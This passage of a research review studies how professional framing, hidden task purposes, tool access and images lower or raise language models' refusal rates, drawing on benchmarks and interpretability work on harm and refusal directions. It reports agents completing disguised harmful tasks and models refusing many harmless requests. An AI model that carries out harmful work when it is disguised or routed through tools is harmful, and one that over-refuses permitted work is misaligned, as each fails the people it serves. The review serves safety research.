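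Claiming a professional role can also make a model refuse more often. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, small models were asked to extract key facts from Swiss criminal judgments, a harmless task. On the English texts, Llama 3.1 8B refused 18.8 percent of the paragraphs when no role was stated and 69.0 percent when the user claimed to work for a national supreme court. Gemma 4 and Qwen3 refused almost no paragraphs either way. Models may differ in whether they treat a professional role as a sign of legitimacy or of a sensitive subject.

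Leaving facts out of a request has a clearer effect on refusal. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do About It?*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) had a language model rewrite requests for help with research misconduct, changing one feature each time. They kept 116 rewrites that passed a check for unwanted changes and gave the original and rewritten requests to eight models. Stating the facts that the finished text would hide or misrepresent raised refusal from 49 to 65 percent. Stating the user's personal motive raised it from 55 to 63 percent.

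The 16-point effect of stating the hidden facts is about as large as the reframing effect Liu and colleagues found in GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. The tasks and models differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But the similarity makes it more plausible that work-like requests succeed partly because they contain less evidence of harm, apart from any effect of their professional tone.

When prompts expressed a wish to improve the document instead of an intention to mislead, which is closer to professional framing, refusal fell only from 44 to 41 percent. With just 13 usable prompts, the experiment couldn't have detected a modest effect. Turning an instruction into a question about whether the act was acceptable made the largest difference, raising refusal from 52 to 88 percent. This result is less informative than it looks, because a model that answers "no" to such a question is both objecting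 to the misconduct and giving the judgment the user asked for.

### Hidden purposes in longer tasks

Agents with tools can encounter the same disguises partway through a longer task. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* (2026) reports that, across 1,040 matched pairs and three models, refusal rates were 10.9 to 40.2 points lower when a harmful request took the form of tool operations. However, Rodríguez and colleagues found that access to tools can lower refusal even when the request isn't reworded.

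Ma and colleagues found that refusals fell as a task's purpose became better hidden. Their test set, OASIS, has 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones. The harmful tasks cover every combination of three levels of concealment and three lengths. The agents use 53 simulated general-purpose tools, such as web search, that can serve good or bad ends.

The effect of concealment supports the explanation that agents are less likely to refuse harmful tasks that look routine, but there are two reservations. Each cell of the grid contains different tasks, so those that hide their purpose better may also differ in the harm they would do. The tasks also hide their purpose in different ways. Some place it inside a plausible workflow, while others use rhetoric common in attacks on chatbots, which doesn't look like office work.

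Ma and colleagues also ran every task with the correct tool supplied at each step, so the agent only had to fill in the details. Qwen3-235B-Thinking then refused 70.1 percent of harmful tasks, up from 27.2 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 78.1 percent, up from 39.5 percent. Refusals of harmless tasks stayed at 1.7 percent for the Qwen model and rose from 1.7 to 5.0 percent for Gemini, so the added caution was mostly limited to harmful tasks. The researchers think planning a task competes with judging its safety. A simpler possibility is that the correct tools reveal what the user is trying to do.

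An agent can also discover a task's hidden purpose while working on it. GPT-5 refused 19.2 percent of the OASIS tasks before acting and another 57.1 percent after starting. Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused 72.3 percent before acting and only 2.1 percent after starting. A test that counted only initial refusals would have ranked GPT-5 near the bottom of the eight models.

To measure how much harm an agent does before it stops, the team calculated

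Harm progression = Σ eₖhₖ / Σ hₖ

where hₖ is 1 if step k is harmful and 0 otherwise, and eₖ is 1 if the agent carried out that step. The average was 0.137 for GPT-5, compared with 0.242 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct and 0.789 for Qwen3-32B. GPT-5's late refusals therefore still prevented most of the harmful steps.

*SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026) uses 275 tasks drawn from professional life. Of these, 195 are harmless assignments from GDPval, a test of economically valuable work, with an unsafe instruction added. The other 80 are new. In one, a school social worker asks an agent to write a long report on a pupil and leave out the pupil's aggressive behavior. The instructions are on average about eight times as long as AgentHarm's. The agents can run code, search the web and work with files.

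The share of tasks with unsafe results ranged from 22.3 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 76.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 at 47.3 percent and GPT-5.2 at 32.8 percent. Because the judge counted unfinished tasks as safe, these rates may understate how willing the agents were to comply. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was far above its 0.7 percent in Bugaud's test. The tests define harm differently, but a model that rejects an openly harmful request may still accept a single improper instruction in a long, otherwise legitimate assignment.

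SafePro shows that agents often fail on professional tasks, but it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the tasks' professional appearance. Measuring that would require comparing each task with a bluntly worded version. The harms are also subtler than those in most earlier tests, and agents might miss them in any setting.

### Recognizing the harm and helping anyway

Agents might carry out disguised requests because they don't recognize the harm, or because they recognize it but still don't refuse. Zhou and colleagues tested this by asking three models whether each SafePro instruction was unsafe, without asking them to carry it out. They adjusted the question so that each model wrongly flagged fewer than 4 percent of the original harmless tasks.

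| Model | Flagged the instruction as unsafe when asked | Avoided the unsafe result as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.1% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.5% | 44.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0% | 77.7% |

All three models recognized many more unsafe instructions than they avoided. But Gemini 3 Flash missed 27 percent of the instructions even when its only task was to look for harm.

The scientific-misconduct study found a wider gap. Each of its 270 scenarios has one legitimate version and four improper ones, ranging from open to covert. Meguimtsop and Acuna asked eight models in separate conversations whether each request would involve misconduct. The models classified 98 percent of the most open versions and 91 percent of the most covert as misconduct. When users made the requests, the refusal rate fell from 85 percent for the most open versions to 33 percent for the most covert.

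The 91 percent overstates how well the models detect misconduct, since they also flagged about a quarter of the legitimate requests, though they refused only 2 percent of these when asked to do the work. In signal detection terms, these averages give a d' of about 2.0 for the judgments and 1.6 for the refusals, while the criterion rises from −0.33 to 1.25. The models are therefore somewhat worse at separating covert misconduct from legitimate work when they act on a request, but the larger change is that they need much stronger evidence before they object. These figures are rough because they pool eight quite different models.

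Bugaud also reports a gap between knowledge and action. In 79 percent of the surveillance cases, a model described the harm well in response to one prompt but gave harmful guidance in response to the other, compared with 4 percent of the trafficking cases. But the first prompt told the model to identify a harm, so a good answer doesn't show that the model would have noticed the harm unprompted. Similarly, the OASIS agents rated more than 99 percent of the harmful tasks as potentially harmful when asked beforehand, but Ma and colleagues give no such figure for harmless tasks.

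If models have knowledge that they don't use, a reminder should help. Meguimtsop and Acuna told the models to state whether a request would assist misconduct before responding. Refusal of the most covert requests rose from 33 to 76 percent, and refusal of legitimate ones from 2 to 6 percent. Calculated from these averages, d' rises to about 2.3, so the models became better at telling the two apart as well as more willing to refuse. DeepSeek-V3.2's refusal rate on the most covert requests rose from 8.5 to 86 percent, but Llama 4 Maverick's rose only from 5.6 to 31.1 percent.

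In SafePro, a general instruction to refuse anything unsafe, unethical or illegal helped much less, lowering unsafe results by 5 to 10 points. In the misconduct study, the other reminder, which listed ten specific principles of research conduct, worked nearly as well as the instruction to assess the request first. The general instruction may have helped less because it lacked specific guidance, but SafePro's longer and more varied tasks could also explain the difference.

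Guard models did worse than general-purpose models at spotting harm in professional instructions. On SafePro, gpt-oss-safeguard detected 50.5 percent of the unsafe instructions and Qwen3Guard 10.9 percent. The three general-purpose models detected 88 to 92 percent when their prompt included definitions of the risk categories. Because gpt-oss-safeguard had a similar written policy, a lack of definitions can't explain its lower score.

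## What access to tools changes inside the model

Rodríguez and colleagues varied a model's access to tools while keeping the request the same. They tested eight open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on AgentHarm's harmful tasks. They also examined the models' internal states to find out whether a model with tools stops detecting the harm, or still detects it but refuses less often.

### Five settings for the same request

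In the chat setting, the system prompt described the model only as a helpful assistant, and a line after the request told it to answer in plain prose. In the second setting, an agent-style system prompt described a live environment with tools that carry out real actions, told the model to call a tool rather than describe the steps, and left it to judge which requests to carry out. The model had no tools in this setting.

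In the next two settings, the model saw the functions needed for the task and seven general ones, such as sending e-mail or running code, but still had to answer in prose. One of these settings left out the sentence about calling tools because the agent-style prompt conflicts with an instruction to write prose. In the last setting, the model had the tools, the full agent-style prompt and a closing line telling it to use the tools to carry out the task. The researchers wrote three phrasings of each closing line and collected eight answers to each.

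| Refusal of harmful tasks | Chat | Agent-style prompt, no tools | Tools visible, call sentence removed | Tools visible, full prompt | Told to act | Total change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% | −43.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% | −84.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% | −67.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% | −27.1 |
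| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% | −15.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% | −27.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% | −20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% | −28.4 |

The agent-style prompt had no consistent effect by itself. It clearly raised refusal in two models, by about 8 points each, and lowered it in one by less than 2. Visible tools lowered refusal in all eight models, by 6 to 39 points even without the instruction to call them. With that instruction, the total drop was 15.5 to 84.4 points.

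Refusal rates in chat are a poor predictor of refusal rates with tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost equally often in chat, but when told to act, Llama refused 9.6 percent of the tasks and Gemma refused 78 percent.

The system prompt mattered more once tools were available. Restoring the sentence about calling tools lowered refusal by another 2 to 16 points. Cartagena and Teixeira found a much larger effect when they tested leading models with tools. Across their three system prompts, the share of runs without a forbidden call varied by 21 to 57 points, depending on the model. However, one of those prompts stressed safety and another encouraged tool use. The small effect that Rodríguez and colleagues found therefore applies to describing a model as an agent, not to system prompts in general.

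### What the constant wording rules out

All five settings use the same harmful words, so a reaction to those words can't by itself explain why refusal fell. Disguise can't explain the drop either, because the tasks stayed just as openly malicious.

The wording could still matter more in one setting than in another. Testing that would require a factorial design that varies both.

Adding tools also changed some text outside the request. The function descriptions made the prompt longer, and the closing line told the model to act instead of asking it for prose. The study used three phrasings, so it is unlikely that one odd sentence caused the result, but the study can't fully separate the effect of having tools from the effect of reading about them.

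A smaller test kept the system prompt constant too. Rodríguez and colleagues wrote 250 scenarios in which the user asks the model to send someone private information about a third party. The system prompt prohibited this both in chat and with a tool. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6 percent of the requests in chat and 0.4 percent when told to use the tool, and Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell from 86.4 percent to zero. Gemma-4-12B's rate fell by only 8 points, and gpt-oss-20b's showed no clear change. The rule in the system prompt therefore did not prevent the drop in most models.

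Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, reports a similar result for rules about financial transactions. Across 1,500 scenarios, two models never broke the rules when they could only write text, but broke them in up to 85 percent of cases when they had tools. The study didn't test models that could see the tools but had to answer in prose, so it can't separate the effect of seeing tools from the effect of being able to use them.

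### How much of the drop is a counting effect

Rodríguez and colleagues used a guard model to classify chat replies as refusals or not. When the model had tools, a program instead checked whether it had called one of the functions the task needed. That check would miss a harmful answer written in prose, and it could count a failed attempt as a refusal. Both errors would make the drop in refusals look smaller than it was.

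The chat setting has the opposite problem, since a model without tools may decline only because it can't do the task. On harmful tasks, between 0.2 and 5.2 percent of replies mentioned only missing abilities. That is too little to explain most of the drops, although Gemma-4-12B had the highest share and its whole drop was only 15.5 points. Many other refusals gave no reason, including 65 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's replies.

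In chat, the eight models declined 30 to 82 percent of the harmless tasks. Many of those replies mentioned missing tools, but models also called harmless tasks harmful, in 5 percent of replies for Llama-3.1-70B and 53 percent for gpt-oss-20b. The high refusal rates in chat on harmful tasks therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to help, not just recognition of harm.

A model's refusal rate in single answers seems to be a fairly good guide to its refusal rate in longer tasks. When the models worked through AgentHarm tasks over many turns, their refusal rates differed from the single-answer rates by 6 percentage points on average, in no consistent direction. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 32 percent of the longer tasks but 8 percent in single answers. It was also the worst at completing the longer tasks.

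### Measuring harm inside the model

As with routine framing, we can't tell from refusal rates alone whether tools make a request seem less harmful to the model or raise the level of harm at which it refuses. Rodríguez and colleagues tried to distinguish these two effects using a harm direction, a pattern in the model's internal state that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

They recorded the internal state at the last position before the reply, for harmful AgentHarm tasks and for their harmless counterparts. They averaged the states within each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1:

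r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

A request's harm reading is then x · r, where x is the model's internal state for that request. This multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the products, so a state further in the harmful direction gets a higher reading. To keep the test fair, the researchers measured each task with a direction computed from other tasks.

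They computed one direction from the chat setting and another from the setting where the model was told to act. The score below is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful task gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

| Source of the direction | Score on chat requests | Score on requests with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.811–0.947 | 0.758–0.913 |
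| Tools | 0.732–0.941 | 0.735–0.921 |

The ranges cover the eight models. The scores are mostly somewhat lower with tools but still far above chance, and a direction from one setting also works in the other. A model with tools therefore still contains information that distinguishes the harmful tasks from the harmless ones.

That information need not be an understanding of harm, since the two groups of AgentHarm tasks also differ in vocabulary.

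### A higher threshold with tools

The researchers then compared refusal rates with tools and in chat at equal harm readings. With tools, the models complied below a certain reading and refused above it, and the change was fairly sharp. In chat, they refused at almost any reading. Among the third of harmful tasks with the lowest readings, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat. The gap was smaller among the most harmful third.

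Rodríguez and colleagues define the refusal threshold as the reading at which a model refuses half the time. With tools, the threshold lay within the range of the harmful tasks in all eight models. In chat, it lay below that range in five models, because those models refused even most of the mildest tasks. The direction of the difference is clear, but its size in those five models is extrapolated.

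The harm readings also fell with tools. In the seven dense models (those that use all their parameters for every word), 81 to 100 percent of the tasks had a lower reading. Tools seem to shift the whole internal state, and the harm reading with it, rather than specifically making requests seem less harmful. In every model, the shift along the harm direction ranked between the 26th and 60th percentile of shifts along 400 random directions.

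This general shift can't explain the higher threshold. If the lower readings are a side effect of the new setting, correcting for the shift would raise all the readings with tools, and the threshold with them, making the difference from chat larger.

A more serious problem is that the researchers took the harm reading just before the reply, when the model may already have settled whether to refuse. At that point, the harm direction points nearly the same way as the direction that separates refused requests from accepted ones. Their similarity was 76 to 97 percent of the highest value the data allowed. The harm reading may therefore partly measure an emerging refusal, which would help produce a sharp threshold.

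The reading probably reflects more than the model's final decision. When told to act, Llama-3.1-8B refused fewer than one in ten harmful tasks, yet the reading still separated harmful from harmless tasks with a score of 0.892. Because the model nearly always complied, its final decision can't explain that much separation, although a weak inclination to refuse might.

### Partly different neurons

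The harm directions for the two settings are related but far from identical. Their cosine similarity ranged from 0.22 to 0.71, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Two estimates from separate tasks in the same setting had a similarity of 0.94 to 0.99, so sampling error can't explain the difference between settings.

To find out where the difference comes from, Rodríguez and colleagues measured how much each neuron in four late layers adds to the harm reading in each setting. The pattern was almost perfectly repeatable within a setting in the dense models, with a rank correlation of 0.96 to 0.98 between separate groups of tasks, but the correlation between settings was only 0.11 to 0.45.

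They then selected the neurons that contribute mainly in chat and those that contribute mainly with tools, and held each group at its average activity for harmless tasks. With 800 or more neurons, the chat group lowered the harm reading in chat more than the tool group did, and the reverse was true with tools. This held in all seven dense models, and the selected neurons also had more effect than random ones of similar importance.

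This is good evidence that partly different neurons produce the harm reading in the two settings. But the experiment didn't measure refusal, so it doesn't show that these neurons cause the drop in refusals. The pattern was inconsistent for attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. It also did not hold in gpt-oss-20b, a model that sends each word through only some of its neurons.

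### Judging harm and producing a refusal

If a model can recognize harm and still comply, recognition and refusal must be at least partly separate. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that adding one direction to a model's internal state makes it refuse harmless instructions. Researchers often treated that direction as a measure of harm as well, so recognition and refusal looked like one thing in earlier work.

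Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) questioned this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared models' internal representations at two positions in the prompt: the last word or word fragment of the user's request, and a slightly later point, after the fixed markers that separate the request from the reply. Cases where a model accepts a harmful instruction or refuses a harmless one help distinguish harmfulness from refusal. Harmful instructions that the model accepted resembled other harmful instructions at the end of the request, but resembled other accepted instructions just before the reply. Harmless instructions that the model refused resembled other harmless instructions at the first position and other refused instructions at the second.

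To test whether the two directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues added a question after each instruction. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the instruction could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. For harmless instructions, pushing the model's internal state along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

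The first half of this result is more informative than the second, because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless instruction and a typical way to begin a refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* explains that the refusal direction may simply make such words more likely. The "No" answers therefore can't show that the model's judgment was unchanged. The test does show that the two directions have opposite effects, which would not happen if they were the same.

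*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tried to extend the result, with mixed success. The harm direction reversed 33 percent of the answers in a Qwen model. In a Llama model, it reversed 23 percent at first, but none in a stricter test that matched the harm direction's strength to that of random directions.

The difference between readings taken at the end of the request and just before the reply has held up better. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, examined 15 open models using requests that some refused and others accepted. A reading that measures only a shared sense of harm shouldn't follow each model's own decision on such requests. Their statistic for how well a reading follows those decisions is 0 for a reading that all the models share, and about 0.45 for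 a model's own probability of starting a refusal. It was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply.

The reading at the end of the request is thus largely independent of refusal, but it can still be a poor measure of meaning. Mishra and colleagues tested it on 2,248 requests reworded to be misleading on the surface, including harmless instructions with violent-sounding words. Zhao and colleagues' method separated harmful from harmless requests with a median score of 0.62. It reached 0.65 with 2,000 training examples of each kind, while a simple classifier based on words and word pairs scored 0.75 with the same examples. The internal reading may well depend largely on vocabulary.

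Some of the rewording added an argument that made the harmful request seem legitimate, which is close to operational framing. This lowered the score of Zhao and colleagues' method by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the model. A better-trained classifier on the same internal states removed that drop, so the states still contained information about the harm that the simpler method missed. A lower harm reading after professional rewording therefore wouldn't prove that the model had lost the information.

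In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were harmful, exceeded the model's abilities or lacked necessary details. The cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals caused by inability or missing information, which supports counting safety refusals separately from the others in tool experiments.

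However, strengthening any of these directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more harmful and harmless prompts alike, so it got no better at telling them apart, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it phrased its refusals. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core, with additional features for particular kinds of refusal.

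### What readable information proves

Researchers can often extract information from a model's internal state that the model doesn't use. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) showed this with BERT, an early language model. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's internal state whether a word began a phrase. It was right 85 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer. When the researchers removed that information, BERT predicted words as well as before. Removing information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, cut its accuracy at predicting words from 94 to 62 percent. Removing the same number of random directions from the internal state cut it only to 90 percent, so BERT did use the information about parts of speech.

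*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) found the same gap within a single direction in Gemma-2-9B, one that tracks whether a statement is true. Removing features that mattered both to this direction and to the model's output changed up to 27 percent of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing an equal number of features that mattered only to the direction changed 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent.

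The harm scores from Rodríguez and colleagues are readings of this kind. They show that the information is available to a model with tools, which rules out the simplest explanation, that tools erase it. Higher scores go with more refusals, which suggests that the model also uses the information when deciding whether to make a call. This doesn't establish that it does, because a third factor, such as alarming vocabulary, could raise both.

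*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes two stronger tests. Researchers can remove the information and check whether the model's behavior changes, which shows whether the behavior depends on it. They can also use activation patching, which copies part of the internal state from one request into the processing of another, to test whether that part is enough to change the behavior.

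Gupta and colleagues applied the first test to a refusal direction in agents. The reading along this direction fell in four of five models when tools became available, and a low reading predicted an unsafe call fairly well, with scores of 0.76 to 0.86. But the direction is only a partial cause of unsafe calls. Removing it raised the rate of tool calls in some models and lowered it in others, by about 5 to 22 points. After the removal, 64 to 78 percent of calls were unsafe, compared with 61 to 89 percent before.

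Reblitz-Richardson used the second test to find out what refusal depends on in OLMo-3-7B. The test used 42 pairs of similar requests that led to opposite moral judgments. In each pair, increasingly large parts of the model's representation of moral content were copied from one request to the other, to measure how much of a full copy's effect each part reproduced.

| Directions copied | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
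|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Moral judgment kept changing as more directions were copied, while refusal stopped changing after the first few. The change in refusal stayed close to what a single harm direction could produce. In this model, refusal seems to depend on a narrow harm signal and to leave out much of what the model uses to judge right and wrong.

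The sample is small, and the 95 percent interval for an overall measure of the gap between judgment and refusal includes zero. OLMo also refuses few harmful requests to begin with. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refusal responded to the moral content about as strongly as judgment did (85 and 79 percent). Removing the refusal direction lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgments from 75 to 60 percent but hardly changed OLMo's. Recognition and refusal are therefore easier to separate in some models than in others. The models had no tools in any of these patching tests.

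## Images, image tools and the form of a visual task

When someone sends a multimodal model a picture with a request, the harm can lie in the words, in the picture, or only in the combination. For example, "How can I do this?" is harmless by itself but becomes a request for help with stealing when the picture shows a pickpocket at work. Researchers have found that changing the words, the picture, the image tools or the kind of answer the user wants can each affect how often models refuse.

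### Harmful words and harmful pictures

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a factorial experiment on ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Using 472 harmful requests, they combined three kinds of text with eight image conditions. The text was the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image. The image conditions included no image, a blank image, a random everyday photograph, a picture of a harmful scene, and the harmful request shown as an image of text.

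The table gives refusal rates averaged over the ten models, calculated from the rates for each model.

| Image | Harmful request in the text | Harmless question in the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 2.6% |
| Blank | 92.5% | 4.6% |
| Everyday photograph | 95.0% | 13.9% |
| Harmful picture | 90.9% | 18.0% |
| Harmful request written in the image | 89.4% | 29.2% |

Changing the text moves the refusal rate by 60 to 90 percentage points, while changing the image moves it by at most 27. The effect of harmful pictures is smaller than it appears in the last column, because an everyday photograph already raises refusal of harmless questions to 13.9 percent, and a harmful picture adds only about 4 points more. Some models may have refused simply because the question was unrelated to the photograph.

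The neutral instruction gives the clearest comparison between words and pictures, since all the harm is in the image. On average, the models refused 87.5 percent of the time when the image contained the written request and 65.3 percent when it showed a harmful scene. All ten models refused the written request more often, and InternVL3.5-8B had one of the larger gaps, at 89.2 versus 57.8 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that models read the words in the image and respond much as they do to typed text. That is plausible, but the two images also differ in how much evidence of harm they give, because a written request makes the user's aim explicit and a picture of a harmful scene leaves it open.

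The researchers also searched inside the models for neurons that cause refusal. Using text-only requests, they found 88 per model on average. Holding these neurons at their average activity for safe requests lowered refusal of harmful requests by 43 points, and by 20 points when the harm was only in the picture. When they repeated the search with harmful pictures, they found at most nine neurons per model, and suppressing those had no consistent effect on new pictures. Harm in a picture therefore seems to influence refusal partly through neurons that also respond to harmful text. In two of the models, however, suppressing the text neurons mainly removed stock refusal phrases and had much less effect on the decision to refuse.

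### How an empty image can matter too

Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends "primarily on the text query, not the image". Zhang, Feng and colleagues call this incorrect, based on their blank-image experiment. They tested 22 settings, each a model with its reasoning mode on or off, using 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, all from OR-Bench. The blank image clearly shifted the refusal threshold in 17 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser.

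Some of the shifts were large. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0 percent of the harmless requests without an image and 74.1 percent with one. In a version of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, refusal of harmful requests fell from 61.8 to 29.3 percent. In 14 settings, refusal changed clearly on both the harmful and the harmless requests, and the two rates always moved in the same direction. The content of the image made little difference, since the shifts from one ordinary photograph correlated at 0.97 with those from the blank image.

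The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because their requests were at different distances from the threshold for refusal. Li and colleagues kept a harmful request only if at least eight of their ten models refused it as plain text. Most such requests are far above the threshold, so shifting it somewhat doesn't change whether models refuse them. Suppose an image lowers the threshold by 0.5 on the signal detection scale. A refusal rate of 50 percent would rise to 69 percent, but one of 97 percent would rise only to 99 percent.

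Qwen3-VL-8B, which both studies tested, shows almost exactly this pattern. With the blank image, it refused 77.6 percent of OR-Bench's risky-sounding harmless requests, up from 50.3 percent. Its refusal of harmful requests rose from 96.9 to 98.5 percent in the same study, and from 97.0 to 98.5 percent in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The choice of models also matters. The ten that Li and colleagues tested did not include LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral-12B, the two with the largest drops in refusal of harmful requests.

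The text therefore provides most of the evidence of harm, but the presence of an image can change how much evidence a model needs before it refuses. "Primarily the text" is a fair summary for requests that models strongly refuse, and Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to these. For borderline requests, the image's effect is too large to leave out.

Tests inside the models support the idea of a shifted threshold. These models process their input from left to right, so an image placed after the request can't change how the model has represented the request. Refusal still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19 settings where the image came second. Zhang, Feng and colleagues also measured the average change that the blank image makes to Qwen3-VL-8B's internal state just before the reply. The image raised refusals from 44 to 81 out of 100 harmless requests. Adding the internal change without the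 image raised them to 65, while a random change of the same size had no clear effect.

So the researchers can reproduce about half of the image's effect in this model at the last step before the answer. They tried this on only one model, and they don't claim to know whether the image also changes the model's judgment of harm. They also can't explain why an image makes some models stricter and others more lenient.

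### The same requests with and without image tools

Many multimodal models can now use tools to inspect an image before answering. The model calls a tool, processes the result and repeats these steps until it replies. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested 11 models on the same harmful requests with and without this loop. The requests were 7,937 image-text pairs from three existing test sets, MM-SafetyBench, VLSBench and HoliSafe. With the tools, the models could label objects, zoom in, extract text or run code on the image.

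A language model judged the answers, and its labels matched human labels on 97 of 100. It counted an answer as a refusal failure if the tested model went along with the request without identifying the risk. Answers with a suitable warning counted as safe, so this measure is somewhat more lenient than one that accepts only refusals.

| Refusal failures, averaged over the three test sets | Without tools | With tools | Change (points) |
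|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% | +2.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 39.4% | 42.1% | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 40.7% | 43.8% | +3.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% | +4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% | +4.7 |
| AdaReasoner | 66.3% | 71.2% | +4.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 34.6% | 39.8% | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 28.5% | 36.9% | +8.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% | +10.4 |
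| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% | +12.6 |

Failures rose for every model on every test set, by an average of 5.7 points, from 32.3 to 38.0 percent. The direction of the effect is therefore clear, but its size is less certain. Takehi and colleagues also report how many requests changed outcome in each direction. If those counts cover all the requests, the average rise would be about 5.0 points. The rise would be 3.7 points for Qwen3-VL and 5.1 for Kimi-K2.6, roughly half the figures in the table.

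Gemini-3-Flash has a built-in mode for inspecting images with tools, which the researchers tested separately because they couldn't control its tools. The model's failure rate was 33.1 percent in ordinary use and 48.2 percent in this mode, so the problem is evidently not limited to the tool loop that the researchers built.

The study included no harmless requests, so signal detection can't show whether the tools made the models worse at recognizing harm or more willing to help with everything. Text-only models with tools still carry readable information about harm but have a higher threshold for refusing, and the same may be true of these models.

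### What the tool controls rule out

Zooming in could crop out the harmful part of a picture. To test this, Takehi and colleagues gave the models only the zoom tool, and in one condition replaced it with a fake that always returned the original picture. Failures averaged 34.0 percent with the real tool and 34.2 percent with the fake one, so cropping can't explain much. The control doesn't cover the other tools, which return object labels or text. It also doesn't show that tool results are irrelevant, because the fake zoom still added a picture to the conversation.

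The instructions could also have caused the increase. In the main experiment, the system prompt described a repeated cycle of looking, searching and reviewing, and the version without tools described a similar cycle of careful observation. The researchers compared these prompts with much shorter ones in a two-by-two test on five commercial models.

| Refusal failures | Without tools | With tools | Effect of tools (points) |
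|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 22.0% | 25.8% | +3.8 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 22.1% | 26.3% | +4.2 |

The step-by-step prompt added at most half a point, and tools had nearly the same effect under both prompts, so long instructions are probably not the cause. But both tool prompts included an instruction to use tools, so this test can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of being told to use them.

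### Context dilution

Takehi and colleagues propose two causes. The first is context dilution, in which tool results pile up between the request and the answer until the harmful purpose has less influence on the model. The request and the picture stay in the conversation throughout, so the model could only be giving them less weight.

Among requests that a model refused without tools, failures with tools were close to zero when it made no tool calls and rose steadily with one, two, and three or more. This is only weak evidence that tool calls cause failures, because the model decides how many calls to make. A model that is going to refuse anyway has little need to inspect the picture, while one that is going to help may inspect it several times. Many decisions were also unstable. On VLSBench, for example, Gemini-3.1-Pro failed on 256 requests only when it had tools and on 193 only when it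 did not. Some requests that a model refused once would therefore probably have produced failures in any second run, with or without tools.

For the second piece of evidence, the researchers discarded a model's final answer after it had used at least one tool, then sent the original question and picture again. The new message didn't mention safety, and the model had to answer without further tool calls. Refusal failures fell in every model and on every test set, by 7.6 percent on average. If this is a relative change, it equals about 2.9 points, or half of the increase that came with tools.

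Repeating the request is a promising mitigation because it requires no training and only one more answer from the model. It is less convincing as a test of context dilution, because the model also got a second attempt with tools switched off, and either change could have made it more cautious. A control in which the model answered again without the request being repeated would separate these explanations. The improvement probably did not come from repeating the picture, since the fake zoom also returned the original picture and failures were no lower than with the real zoom. It is unknown whether repeating the request also makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

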